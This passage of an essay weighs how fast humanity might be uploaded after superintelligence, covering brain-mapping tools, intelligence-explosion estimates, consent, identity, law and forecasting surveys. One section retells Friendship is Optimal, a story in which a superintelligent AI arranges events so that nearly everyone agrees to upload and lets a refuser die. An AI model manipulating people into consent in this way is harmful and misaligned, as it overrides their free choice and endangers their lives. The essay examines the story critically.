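| Working out how neurons behave | choice of experiments, analysis | measuring living tissue |
| Running the model | software and chip design | making the chips and supplying power |
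| Checking the upload | design of the tests | little, if the upload runs fast |

Tracing looks most like mathematics, and it is also where AI has most clearly improved brain mapping. PATHFINDER, for example, made correcting neurons 84 times faster. Even there, people have been too hopeful. In 2011 a commenter on *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a discussion of an article by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, wrote that software could already trace mouse brain tissue with over 95% accuracy, and that no engineer on the project expected much trouble going well beyond that within about ten years. Fifteen years later, people still have to correct the software's mistakes. But those engineers didn't have today's AI, let alone superintelligence.

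Working out how neurons behave is probably the hardest part to speed up, because it requires living tissue and many rounds of experiments. AI has made some discoveries in biology. Mion reports that Anthropic's AI, Claude, found a molecular machine that may be a new way to edit genes, but laboratories still need to test it. According to Constantin, Anthropic's founders told investors that the company's work can cut the time needed to write clinical trial reports "from months to minutes", but this doesn't shorten the trials themselves.

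### How far an intelligence explosion would carry

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the evidence by researchers from universities and leading AI companies. It focuses on explosions driven by software alone, because a company can start using a better AI almost immediately, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

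The most important number in their review is *r*, the returns to research effort. It measures how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research behind it doubles. Like Yudkowsky's *k*, *r* has to stay above 1 for progress to keep speeding up once AIs do all the research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, also bases its model on the returns to software research.

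In the simplest model, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI and the economist Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* were between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. At 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and at 1.9 it takes 72% as long. Yudkowsky's 1996 series assumed that each doubling would take 50% as long as the last.

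If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Chan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and nobody knows whether the experiments needed to improve AI will keep requiring more computing power.

But *r* describes AI research. An explosion could produce a superintelligence very quickly while experiments on rats still held up neuroscience. Chan and colleagues write that an explosion might bring forward cures, and even large-scale atom-by-atom manufacturing, by years or decades. But they acknowledge that AIs better than humans at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

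### Whether fast growth would spread beyond computing

The economist John Quiggin asks whether cheaper computing changes the whole economy or only part of it. His argument depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how much more of it people buy when the price falls. He first made the argument in 2005 on the blog Crooked Timber, writing as John Q, and applied it to the AI boom in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026).

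If the elasticity is 1, halving the price doubles the amount people buy, so they spend the same as before. At 1.5, spending rises by about 41% with each halving and grows 32-fold after ten. At 0.5, ten halvings shrink spending to 1/32 of what it was. Computing therefore either takes up a growing share of the economy or becomes almost free and stops mattering much to growth. Its share stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to 1, which is why Quiggin calls this a knife-edge. He thinks the value has been close to 1 for decades.

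In 2005 he gave communications as an example of an industry that had crossed over. After decades in which productivity grew 4 or 5% a year, technical progress there jumped to about 70% a year once messages became digital. But his copy of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* took six weeks to reach him from the United States, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship.

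In November 2026 Quiggin thought AI might transform fields such as coding and mathematics while leaving most others largely unaffected. He found this slightly more plausible than AI taking over the economy, but added that no one could tell for sure. If he is right, superintelligence could arrive without producing many brain scanners. Uploading would make people's lives digital, as the internet did with messages, but each person would first need a physical brain scan.

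However, elasticity describes demand for the computing people can buy now, most of which can't do physical work. If AI could run robots that did most physical jobs, cheaper computing would also make construction and laboratory work cheaper. Demand for computing might then grow much faster than in the past.

Economists at Epoch AI have studied that possibility. A commenter under Harris's summary cited a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The commenter argued that if AI can do most jobs and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers, standard growth models predict ever-faster growth, even if new ideas keep getting harder to find. Another commenter replied that most economists are still sceptical.

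In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought estimated how fast such growth might be. They expected AI to begin by directing human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories that needed no people could then double in number about once a year with current technology. Nanotechnology might eventually shorten the doubling time to weeks or days.

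An industry that started by uploading 1,000 people a year would take 22 years to reach eight billion people if its capacity doubled every year, and about a year and a half if it doubled every three weeks. Starting at 10,000 a year would shorten the 22 years by only about three, to 19.

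## Whether everyone would agree to be uploaded, and who would decide

Even if the scanners existed, the emulations worked and nobody had to pay for them, uploading everyone would still require nearly everyone to agree, or somebody able and willing to upload people who had refused. Yudkowsky's Sysop would have been able to force people, but Yudkowsky gave everyone the right to refuse. The speed of uploading would therefore depend partly on how many people agreed at first and how long the rest took to change their minds.

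### Whether the upload would be conscious, and whether it would be you

Chalmers thinks the key question for someone deciding whether to upload is "will I survive?" The answer depends on whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

Some philosophers think only living things can be conscious. They can argue that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, so a simulated brain may not feel anything. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, not on what they are made of. Chalmers defends their view with a thought experiment in which devices gradually replace a patient's neurons. Each device does exactly what the old neuron did, so the patient talks and acts as before. If consciousness disappeared, it either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded bit by bit. If it faded, a patient whose vision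 had turned black and white would still sincerely praise the colours of a sunset. Chalmers finds it much easier to believe that the patient stays fully conscious.

This is a strong argument, but nobody could check its conclusion by asking patients. The devices copy what the neurons do, so the patients would say they were conscious whether or not they were.

Even a conscious upload might be somebody else. The best argument that destructive uploading is death begins with a scanner that copies a man called Dave without harming him. Biological Dave keeps his house and friends, and most people would call digital Dave a copy. If the copy isn't Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see how killing the original could make the copy Dave.

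The best argument that people would survive destructive uploading starts with a man whose doctors replace 1% of his brain each month. No single replacement seems to kill him, so he seems to survive all 100. The doctors could do the same thing over hours, then minutes, then seconds, and it is hard to say at what speed the procedure would kill him. At the limit, they replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading.

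Chalmers leans towards the second argument, but he would hesitate to upload destructively. He would be happy to do it gradually. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% thought or leaned towards thinking that a person would survive teleportation that destroyed the body and rebuilt it from new matter, while 31% thought or leaned towards thinking that the person would die. Even people who want to upload can doubt that it would work. Mark Gubrud, who writes about new technologies, describes a philosophy professor who "would love to be uploaded" but was about to tell a transhumanist meeting at Harvard why it wouldn't work.

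The choice of method is a problem for the view that everyone would be uploaded at once. The method people would trust most requires putting machines inside living brains, and many people would regard the easier method, slicing up the brain, as suicide. Chalmers expects these doubts to fade once people have friends and relatives who have replaced part of their brains and seem normal. That is plausible, but it would take time, because some people would have to go first and then live among the doubters.

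### Religion, the body and whoever runs the computer

Stross expected the fight over uploading to be worse than the one over abortion. Many religions teach that a soul outlives the body, and uploading would offer a rival afterlife. A survey of 1,007 people in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* gives him some support. Those who believed in a soul or an afterlife, and also felt strongly that their lives mattered, were the least likely to approve of uploading.

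In four studies with 952 participants, the Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues also found that older people condemned uploading more, as did people who valued purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters. Science-fiction fans approved of it more, as did people who feared death and people who condemned suicide. Apparently many people who condemn suicide don't think uploading is a form of it. The LessWrong post *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload* summarises the studies.

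Some people who approve of uploading might not want it for themselves, and some who disapprove might still choose it on their deathbeds. But others keep their rules even when facing death. The roughly nine million Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, refuse blood transfusions that could save their lives. If a group that small stayed out, nearly everyone would still upload, but if the world's 1.4 billion Catholics did, about one person in six would not.

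Other people would refuse because they like having a body. In *Appendix K*, Bess compares a brain scan to a recording of one millisecond of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, because a person's life unfolds over years, through a body and among other people. He thinks an accurate scan would have to record many years of brain activity. That seems too demanding, since patients whose brain activity stops during surgery wake up as themselves. But a carpenter might reasonably fear that even a perfect copy of her brain would be miserable without her hands and her workshop.

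Whoever runs the computer could also mistreat an upload. *uploads are impossible* asks what the crowds who have torn down statues of George Washington would do if they could get at his upload. An upload can't run away, and someone who wanted to punish it could do so for a very long time. The piece also warns that if nobody can define what makes a person the same person, operators checking uploads for errors may decide that an upload is "working" when it agrees with their politics.

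### What people say they would do

In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (2024), Thornton, Lang and colleagues asked 128 people whether they would upload if their body were dying. They had just spent about 71 minutes on a website that used clips from the television comedy *Upload* and the video game *Soma* to tell the stories of two uploaded characters. More of them said yes than in a 2020 survey of 82 people, in which almost twice as many refused as accepted. The samples were small and there was no control group, so chance or the stories may explain some of the rise.

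The other figures come from market research. In *Wealthy Americans will go to the extreme to live longer*, Mikhail (2023) reported on a survey of Americans by the venture capital firm Maveron and the consultancy A/B Consulting. Futurism's *Why are we not surprised?* covered the same survey without giving a sample size. RetailWire described a survey by the marketing company VML, and YouGov, in *Computer chip technology*, asked about a much milder step than uploading.

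| Source | Who answered | What they were asked about | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton and colleagues, 2020 survey | 82 people online | uploading if their body were dying | just over 25% |
| Thornton and colleagues, 2023–24 | 128 people online, after the stories | the same | 38% |
| Mikhail | higher-income Americans | downloading their brain to live forever | 41% |
| Futurism | lower-income Americans | downloading their mind into a computer | 19% |
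| RetailWire | consumers | uploading their personality so that AI could bring them back as an avatar after death | 45% interested |
| YouGov | people in 17 countries | getting a brain chip | 20% would consider it |

These figures probably overstate how many people would upload soon after it became possible. Uploading everyone within a few years would mean persuading billions of healthy people, who have much more to lose than someone who is dying. The 45% were interested in something more like the language model trained on a diary, which they could have without shortening their lives. Most of the world is also much poorer than the Americans who were keenest.

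Thornton's participants were not very keen on eternal life in a virtual world, the version that the rapture joke makes fun of. Life as an avatar was the least appealing form of existence they could choose, and just over half wanted a physical body. Only 28% would accept surviving as a copy. More people wanted a fixed term of extra life (41%) than wanted to live forever, and just under a quarter wanted neither. One wrote that there is "a charm in becoming compost." Participants worried most about mental abuse or torture, and what attracted them most by far was being there for loved ones after death.

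People's answers could change a great deal once uploading existed. In September 2020, only about half of American adults said they would get a COVID vaccine if one were available, but by 2023 more than three-quarters had had at least one dose. Suppose 38% of people agreed to upload on the first day, and a tenth of the remaining refusers changed their minds each year. It would take about 24 years for 95% of people to agree, however many scanners were ready. If half changed their minds each year, it would take less than four years.

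### Whether everyone should go together

A person might be willing to wait to be uploaded but afraid of what the first uploads would do in the meantime. With their extra speed, they could get rich, write the laws and take control of the scanners before anyone else joined them.

In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, a commenter asked why the first uploads would necessarily decide to upload everyone else once they had gained power. The commenter had assumed that the proposal was to upload everyone at the same time, or as close to it as possible. Its writer actually proposed starting with a group of more than ten people, choosing the first few batches carefully, and eventually perhaps including everyone, but admitted having no way to guarantee a place. The commenter preferred a long pause in AI development. The question is a good one even though neither of them was advocating simultaneous uploading.

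Uploading some people before others is most worrying if uploads come before superintelligence, as in Hanson's forecast, because the first uploads might then be the most powerful minds in the world. After a singularity, a superintelligence would be more powerful than they were, and if it were benevolent, it could make them keep a promise to upload the rest. If it weren't benevolent, uploading everyone together wouldn't protect anyone. Two less drastic remedies than uploading everyone at once would be to run early uploads at ordinary human speed until everyone had received an offer, and to leave control of the scanners with people who hadn't uploaded.

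The case for starting with volunteers is that some mistakes can't be undone. Suppose a hidden fault ruins one upload in a thousand. If everyone were uploaded at once, it would ruin eight million people. A trial with 3,000 volunteers would have a 95% chance of including at least one person with the fault, though doctors would still have to recognise it.

A trial couldn't reveal whether uploads are conscious, since they would claim to be conscious either way. Someone who is 90% sure that uploads are conscious might reasonably take the risk for themselves. But if everyone uploaded destructively, the same 10% doubt would be a 10% chance that no human ever felt anything again. That couldn't happen as long as some people stayed biological.

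People would also die while waiting, but a trial could start with volunteers who are about to die, and could save some of them. Everyone else could be guaranteed a place in the queue, which would meet much of the demand for fairness without scanning the whole world in the same week.

### An AI that gets everyone to say yes

In *Friendship is Optimal*, a story by Iceman, an AI asks people's permission to upload them and nearly always gets it. According to the story's TV Tropes page, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on *My Little Pony*, and the studio builds an AI princess, Celest-A.I. Her only drive is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies", and her methods are "completely consensual". She invites people to upload and live in the game.

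In *Friendship is Optimal*, the AI understands human psychology and thinks far faster than anyone it talks to. TV Tropes notes that it gains enough influence to arrange events so that almost anyone would agree to upload. Those who stay behind watch civilisation slowly collapse. One man keeps refusing, and the AI lets him die instead of giving him medical aid, according to TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*. In *Always Say No*, a follow-up by Defoloce, most people have already uploaded. TV Tropes describes its hero as a former soldier who helps the AI reach people who are now willing to upload.

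Gwern reports in *MLP* that readers split quite evenly over whether this ending is a utopia or a horrifying dystopia, and that a typical reader thought it "would be hell, but it's better than our world today". *A tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super AGI* is another story about a superintelligence, and its writer saw this ending as a utopia.

The story shows how little a "yes" can mean when one side can keep asking after each refusal and an acceptance is permanent. Someone with a 1% chance of giving in each day would have a 97% chance of giving in within a year.

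The AI also benefits as the alternative to uploading gets worse. In a village of 100 people who would all rather keep living there together, one might upload because she is dying. Her husband follows her, then the village doctor loses hope of filling the empty houses and uploads too, and then the doctor's patients go, until nobody remains. Everyone agreed to upload, but all of them would have voted against emptying the village. This could happen without manipulation, since Thornton's participants most wanted to be with the people they loved.

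A law could limit how often anyone may ask a person to upload, require a waiting period, and keep hospitals and power stations running for the people who stay. Someone with nothing to gain could explain the choice. Each of these protections would make consent more meaningful, but would probably also slow the rollout.

### Whether anyone could stay biological

The post *uploads are impossible* claimed that people on both sides of the AI safety debate wanted to force digital life on everyone else, and gave Hanson and Bostrom as examples. A commenter replied that none of the post's links led to anyone who wanted to upload people against their will, a view the commenter called "a pretty crazy position". The writer had heard leaders of the community say that biology was over, but the commenter was very confident that those leaders would be unhappy with a future in which people couldn't live out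 their lives as biological humans if they wanted to.

The commenter seems to be right about what people have published. Hanson, for instance, expects scanners to eventually reach most people who are *willing*. But the writer also worried that people might have to spend resources supporting digital minds they didn't care about, or lose their say in how humanity divides up space. This is a better objection, because the right to stay biological isn't much use to someone with no income and nowhere to grow food.

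The commenter accepted part of this and thought biological people might find no work if robots could do every job better for a cent an hour. They hoped a universal basic income would give such people a long and rich "early retirement". Another person wanted to keep a human form but replace its biology with something better, and expected to become "a walking server farm". It isn't clear whether someone like that would count as uploaded.

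Clark (2025), in *Import AI 427*, describes an optimistic scenario in which people who upload and people who don't coexist. A tax on computing pays for a very generous welfare system. Later, when uploading becomes possible, people choose whether to merge with machines and leave the planet, upload themselves, or stay on Earth as they are, with machines watching over them all. The scenario assumes that people have already worked out how to make AI do what they want, and even then not everyone chooses to upload.

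### What the law would have to settle

In 2018 the startup Nectome proposed to preserve customers' brains in the hope that someone could later upload them. *Nectome Wants to Preserve Your Brain for Decades* (Donnelly, 2018) pointed out that the process would kill the customer. In most countries, a doctor who did this to a healthy adult would be committing a serious crime, even with written consent. German law, for example, punishes killing someone at their own earnest request with up to five years in prison. The Netherlands lets doctors end a patient's life, but only if the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, so a healthy person wouldn't qualify.

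A California appeals court considered a similar case in 1992. Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician with a brain tumour, wanted a cryonics organisation to freeze him before the tumour destroyed his brain. The court ruled that he had no constitutional right to this kind of help in dying, and left the wider question to lawmakers.

Most American states count a person as dead once all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped, and slicing the brain certainly stops them, though a doctor might argue in court that the patient is still alive as an upload. Gradual replacement would be harder to classify, because the devices would take over each function without a break. The law might therefore treat it more leniently than slicing, just as Chalmers views it more favorably.

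An upload would need some legal standing. If the law treats it as software, it might belong to the company that runs it, and few people would agree to be uploaded on those terms unless they were dying. Idaho and Utah already have laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, and a court there would have to decide whether those laws apply to an uploaded person.

Copies complicate this further. One proposal is to give each original human one vote and one set of rights, which any copies would have to share. This would stop a billionaire from winning an election by making a million copies of himself. It works less well for rights that can't be divided among copies, such as the right not to be tortured.

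Countries would probably answer these questions at very different times. The Netherlands legalised euthanasia in 2002, and 24 years later most countries still forbid it. Some people travel to Switzerland for help in dying, and people who wanted to upload could similarly travel to a country that allowed it. But their own governments might not recognise the uploads as living people, so a woman could be a citizen of the country where she was uploaded and still be legally dead in the country where her husband lived.

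## What forecasters expect, and how such forecasts have fared

Nobody seems to have asked forecasters how likely it is that nearly everyone will be uploaded within a few years of superintelligence. The closest evidence comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. Many of its questions measure time from the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

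In July 2024, will_aldred (2024) posted the question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* on Metaculus. By November 2025, 76 forecasters had answered, and together they gave a 1% chance. By late October 2026, there were 85 forecasters and the chance had risen to 4.5%. The question is part of Metaculus' series *Five Years After AGI* (2024), which tells forecasters to assume that AGI hasn't driven humanity extinct, so fear of extinction can't explain the low number.

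The table shows the crowd's answers to this and related questions. The last column gives the range that contains the middle half of each forecast's probability.

| Question | Forecasters | Date | Answer | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?" | 85 | October 2026 | 4.5% | |
| "Will mind uploading happen before AGI?" | 92 | October 2026 | 0.5% | |
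| "Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension treatment?" | 88 | November 2025 | 65% | |
| "Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?" | 41 | October 2026 | 8.79 billion | 8.4 to 9.28 billion |
| "Five years after AGI, if there are digital people, what will be their population?" | 35 | July 2025 | 375,000 | 659 to 377 million |
| "When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?" | 173 | late 2025 | March 2073 | 2041 to 2204 |
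| Most people uploaded in any five-year period, if someone emulates a whole human brain by 2100 | 52 | late 2025 | 82,500 | hundreds to about 16 million |

These forecasters do expect AGI to transform medicine. In the same month that they gave uploading a 1% chance, they gave widely available radical life extension 65%. Their forecast for the biological population is also close to the United Nations projection for the mid-2030s. The population would be far smaller if billions of people had uploaded destructively by then.

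The last row of the table, from Metaculus' *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019), is the most direct forecast of how fast uploading would spread. Even in the busiest five years, the crowd expects only about one person in 100,000 to upload. But the question ends in 2100, which lowers the estimate. Someone who expects the first emulation in 2095 has to give a low answer, even if they think everyone would follow by 2105.

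Forecasts of the number of digital people vary so widely that the median means little. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, if there are digital people* (2024), forecasters gave a 3.2% chance that there would be more than ten quadrillion, over a million for every human alive. Like Karnofsky's digital people, most of them might not be uploads of anyone now living.

Measuring five years from AGI is a little unfair to the sudden view, which is about what happens after superintelligence. Another 357 Metaculus forecasters expect superintelligence about 28 months after a weak form of AGI, with the middle half of the forecast range running from 8 months to nearly ten years. The five-year window might therefore end only two or three years after superintelligence arrives, or before it does.

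### Surveys of neuroscientists, doctors and people who preserve brains

Neuroscientists expect a much longer wait. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024, asking when someone would first emulate the brain of a worm, a mouse and a human. The median answers were 2045, 2065 and 2125. For a human brain, the median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2075 and 90% by 2200.

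The 2125 date is approximate, because respondents had to pick from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Someone who expected a human emulation in 2112 would also have picked 2125.

The question didn't mention AGI either. A neuroscientist who imagines another century of work at today's pace doesn't necessarily disagree with someone who expects AI to do the same work in ten years. About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters put the first general AI system in November 2030. If they are right, and that system makes neuroscience ten times faster from then on, a forecast of 2125 based on today's pace becomes about 2040.

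The survey also asked whether a preserved brain would be enough to build an emulation. Respondents imagined having a complete structural map of one animal's brain and recordings of brain activity from other members of its species. Their median estimate was a 40% chance that someone could in theory use these to build an emulation with the original animal's long-term memory behaviour. The estimate rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded that animal's own brain cells.

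Medians like these can hide a split. On the related question of whether anyone could in theory decode at least some long-term memories from a well-preserved brain, the neuroscientists' median estimate was 41%, but their answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

Doctors were more doubtful. *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying* reports a survey of 334 doctors in the United States. They were asked to consider an elderly patient whose brain is preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest, with its structure intact down to the synapses. They estimated the chance that enough memory and personality remained to make it possible "to revive this patient, even in the distant future". The median estimate was 25% for any kind of revival, not only uploading.

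The most hopeful answers came from people who work on preserving the dead. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 of the 46 practitioners they invited, between April and June 2025. The respondents gave an average chance of 62% that emulation would "ever be technically able to revive any people" preserved in 2025 or earlier. The question covered real patients, many of whom technicians reached hours after death, but reviving just one of them would count.

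Even this group didn't expect regulators to approve brain preservation soon. McKenzie and colleagues asked when a regulator in a large country would first approve a preservation procedure for medical use, based on signs that it keeps the brain's information intact. Eight of the 22 respondents didn't know, and the most common answer among the rest was between 2060 and 2100.

### Where the 2064 date comes from

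The estimate of a 50% chance of human brain emulation by 2064 comes from a computer model that Sandberg (2014) described in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. People often quote it and mistakenly credit it to the roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008).

The model generates 100,000 possible futures. For each one, it randomly sets how much detail an emulation needs, how quickly computing gets cheaper, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It also sets when serious scanning research begins, within the next 30 years, and how long the scanning and the neuroscience take. Emulation arrives once the computers, the scanner and the neuroscience are all ready. Of the futures in which it arrives, a quarter have it before 2053, half before 2064 and three-quarters before 2080.

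The words "in which it arrives" matter a great deal. In 20% of the futures, computers never become good enough, and the 50% leaves these out. Counting them gives:

0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2064

Even the 40% applies only if brains can be emulated at all, and Sandberg thought nobody could estimate the probability of that. He also warned against taking the 20% seriously as a measure of the chance of failure.

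Earlier versions of the model used different data on computer prices and gave 2059 instead of 2064, but computers never became good enough in 51% of those versions' futures, so the chance of success by 2059 was only about 25%. The newer data let more futures succeed. Many of the extra successes probably needed very powerful computers and so came late, which would make the median later. In *Computing cost floor soon*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson complained about an earlier version's assumption that the price of computing would soon stop falling permanently.

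Sandberg wrote that readers should take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses. The model also doesn't include superintelligence, so it can't show how long uploading would take after a singularity.

It does show that very rapid change could still follow a late first upload. If neuroscience were the last requirement to be met, computers might be extremely cheap by then. In some of these futures, a million dollars could run billions of emulations from the start, though nearly all of them could be copies of a few people.

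### Early superintelligence, late uploading

Forecasts for AI are much earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026) wrote that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

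Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on explosive economic growth, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Even 2040 is 33 years before the Metaculus date for the first human brain emulation and 85 years before the neuroscientists' median. Some of the 173 Metaculus forecasters may not have updated their answers since the emulation question opened in 2019, when most people thought AGI was much further away. This could explain part of the gap.

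Caviola and Saad found a similar pattern within one group in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). In February and March 2025, they surveyed 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that such a system would exist by 2050, and gave a 50% chance that the first one would be AI built with machine learning, but only 15% that it would be a brain simulation, which could be of an animal.

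The respondents gave an 88% chance that some brain simulations could in principle have experiences, higher than for machine learning. But they didn't expect anyone to build one soon, and one respondent pointed to the Human Brain Project's failure to meet its goals.

A few people expect uploading almost immediately after superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, has superintelligence arriving in December 2027. John Clark's mailing-list post *Brain uploading by October 2028?* (2025) describes a forecast in which brain uploading first exists in October 2028. He seems to mean *AI 2027*, since he names one of its authors. If so, the first upload would come ten months after superintelligence.

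The 2026 LessWrong post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, written with help from an AI, gives reasons for a similar delay. Its author thinks emulation is unlikely before AGI. If AGI arrived tomorrow, the first human emulation might take as little as six months, but more realistically over a year. Researchers would have to learn how neurons change over time, test the whole process on mice and then scan a person, mostly in that order.

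But this would be a forecast that the first uploads come early, not that uploading spreads quickly. The post estimates that one upload would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or newer chips with the same total power. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 people. Eight billion people would need 1.6 million times as much computing. If the world's supply kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as the post expects between 2026 and 2027, reaching that level would take about 16 years. A superintelligence would probably make emulations more efficient, which would shorten the wait.

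### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts about AI have mostly been too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of them. The public and the superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted that AI would score 32% on the difficult mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

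Forecasts about brain simulation and nanotechnology, by contrast, have tended to be too early. The simulated human brain that Markram predicted is seven years overdue, and the molecular nanotechnology that Kurzweil predicted is about one year overdue. In 2020 the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to check Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019, and they judged more than half false.

Kurzweil's best-known AI prediction has held up much better. In 1999 he predicted human-level AI by 2029, which most experts thought was far too early. His date is now only about a year earlier than the Metaculus forecast for general AI.

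Moravec's record is similarly mixed. In *Mind Children* he predicted that by 2010 a supercomputer would match the human brain, which he estimated could do about ten trillion calculations a second. Supercomputers reached that speed in about 2000, though the brain may well do much more. In *Robot* he expected mass-produced, general-purpose robots by 2010, with minds roughly at the level of a lizard's, but most household robots that year were vacuum cleaners.

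Todd's result therefore doesn't justify moving every uploading date forward. He scored things like test results and company revenue, which can change within months. AI companies were also spending hundreds of billions of dollars, while funding for brain emulation is in the low tens of millions a year, according to the LessWrong post. A laboratory can test a new AI model on a benchmark in an afternoon, but no upload exists yet, and there is no agreed way to test one.

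Some of these differences might disappear after superintelligence, because brain scanning could get much more money and AI could run the laboratories. The important question would then be how much AI speeds up work on living tissue, and nobody has a track record of forecasting that. On Metaculus, only 35 people have forecast economic growth after AGI. They expect the world economy to be growing at about 7.4% a year five years after AGI, which would double it roughly every ten years. This is fast by historical standards but far too slow for uploading everyone within a few years, unless scanner factories grew much faster than the rest of the economy.

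The Human Genome Project finished in 2003, two years ahead of schedule, so biology projects don't always run late. Sandberg used a similar timescale for scanning a brain. But when the genome project began, scientists already knew how to read DNA and mainly had to do it faster and more cheaply. Sandberg thought the neuroscience was much harder to predict, because researchers wouldn't know what kind of problem it was until they had solved much of it.

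The framing of the question can also change the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, discussed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation also requires people to put the machines to work, but 69 years is a very long time to do that. Sarma and colleagues add that too few AGI forecasts have reached their dates for anyone to know which methods are reliable.

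Small crowds make this worse. The uploading forecast more than quadrupled in under a year, but it rose by only 3.5 percentage points, among fewer than 90 people. Nobody will be able to score it for years, so forecasters have had no chance to learn from their mistakes on similar questions.

Surveys gather views from more specialists, but only from those who choose to reply. Of the general neuroscientists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues contacted, 7.3% responded, despite an offer of $20. People who found emulation ridiculous may have ignored the invitation. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. McKenzie and colleagues expect practitioners to be more optimistic than other scientists, and someone who has spent ten years preserving brains has a strong reason to hope that preservation works, as well as a lot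 of knowledge about it.

The neuroscientists' forecast for worms may be the first of these to be tested. They gave only a 10% chance that anyone would emulate a worm, which has about 300 neurons, by 2035. If somebody does it in the next few years, their dates for mice and people will probably look too late as well. If AI is far better than any human scientist by 2035 and still nobody has emulated a worm, the view that uploading will follow within months of superintelligence will be much harder to defend.
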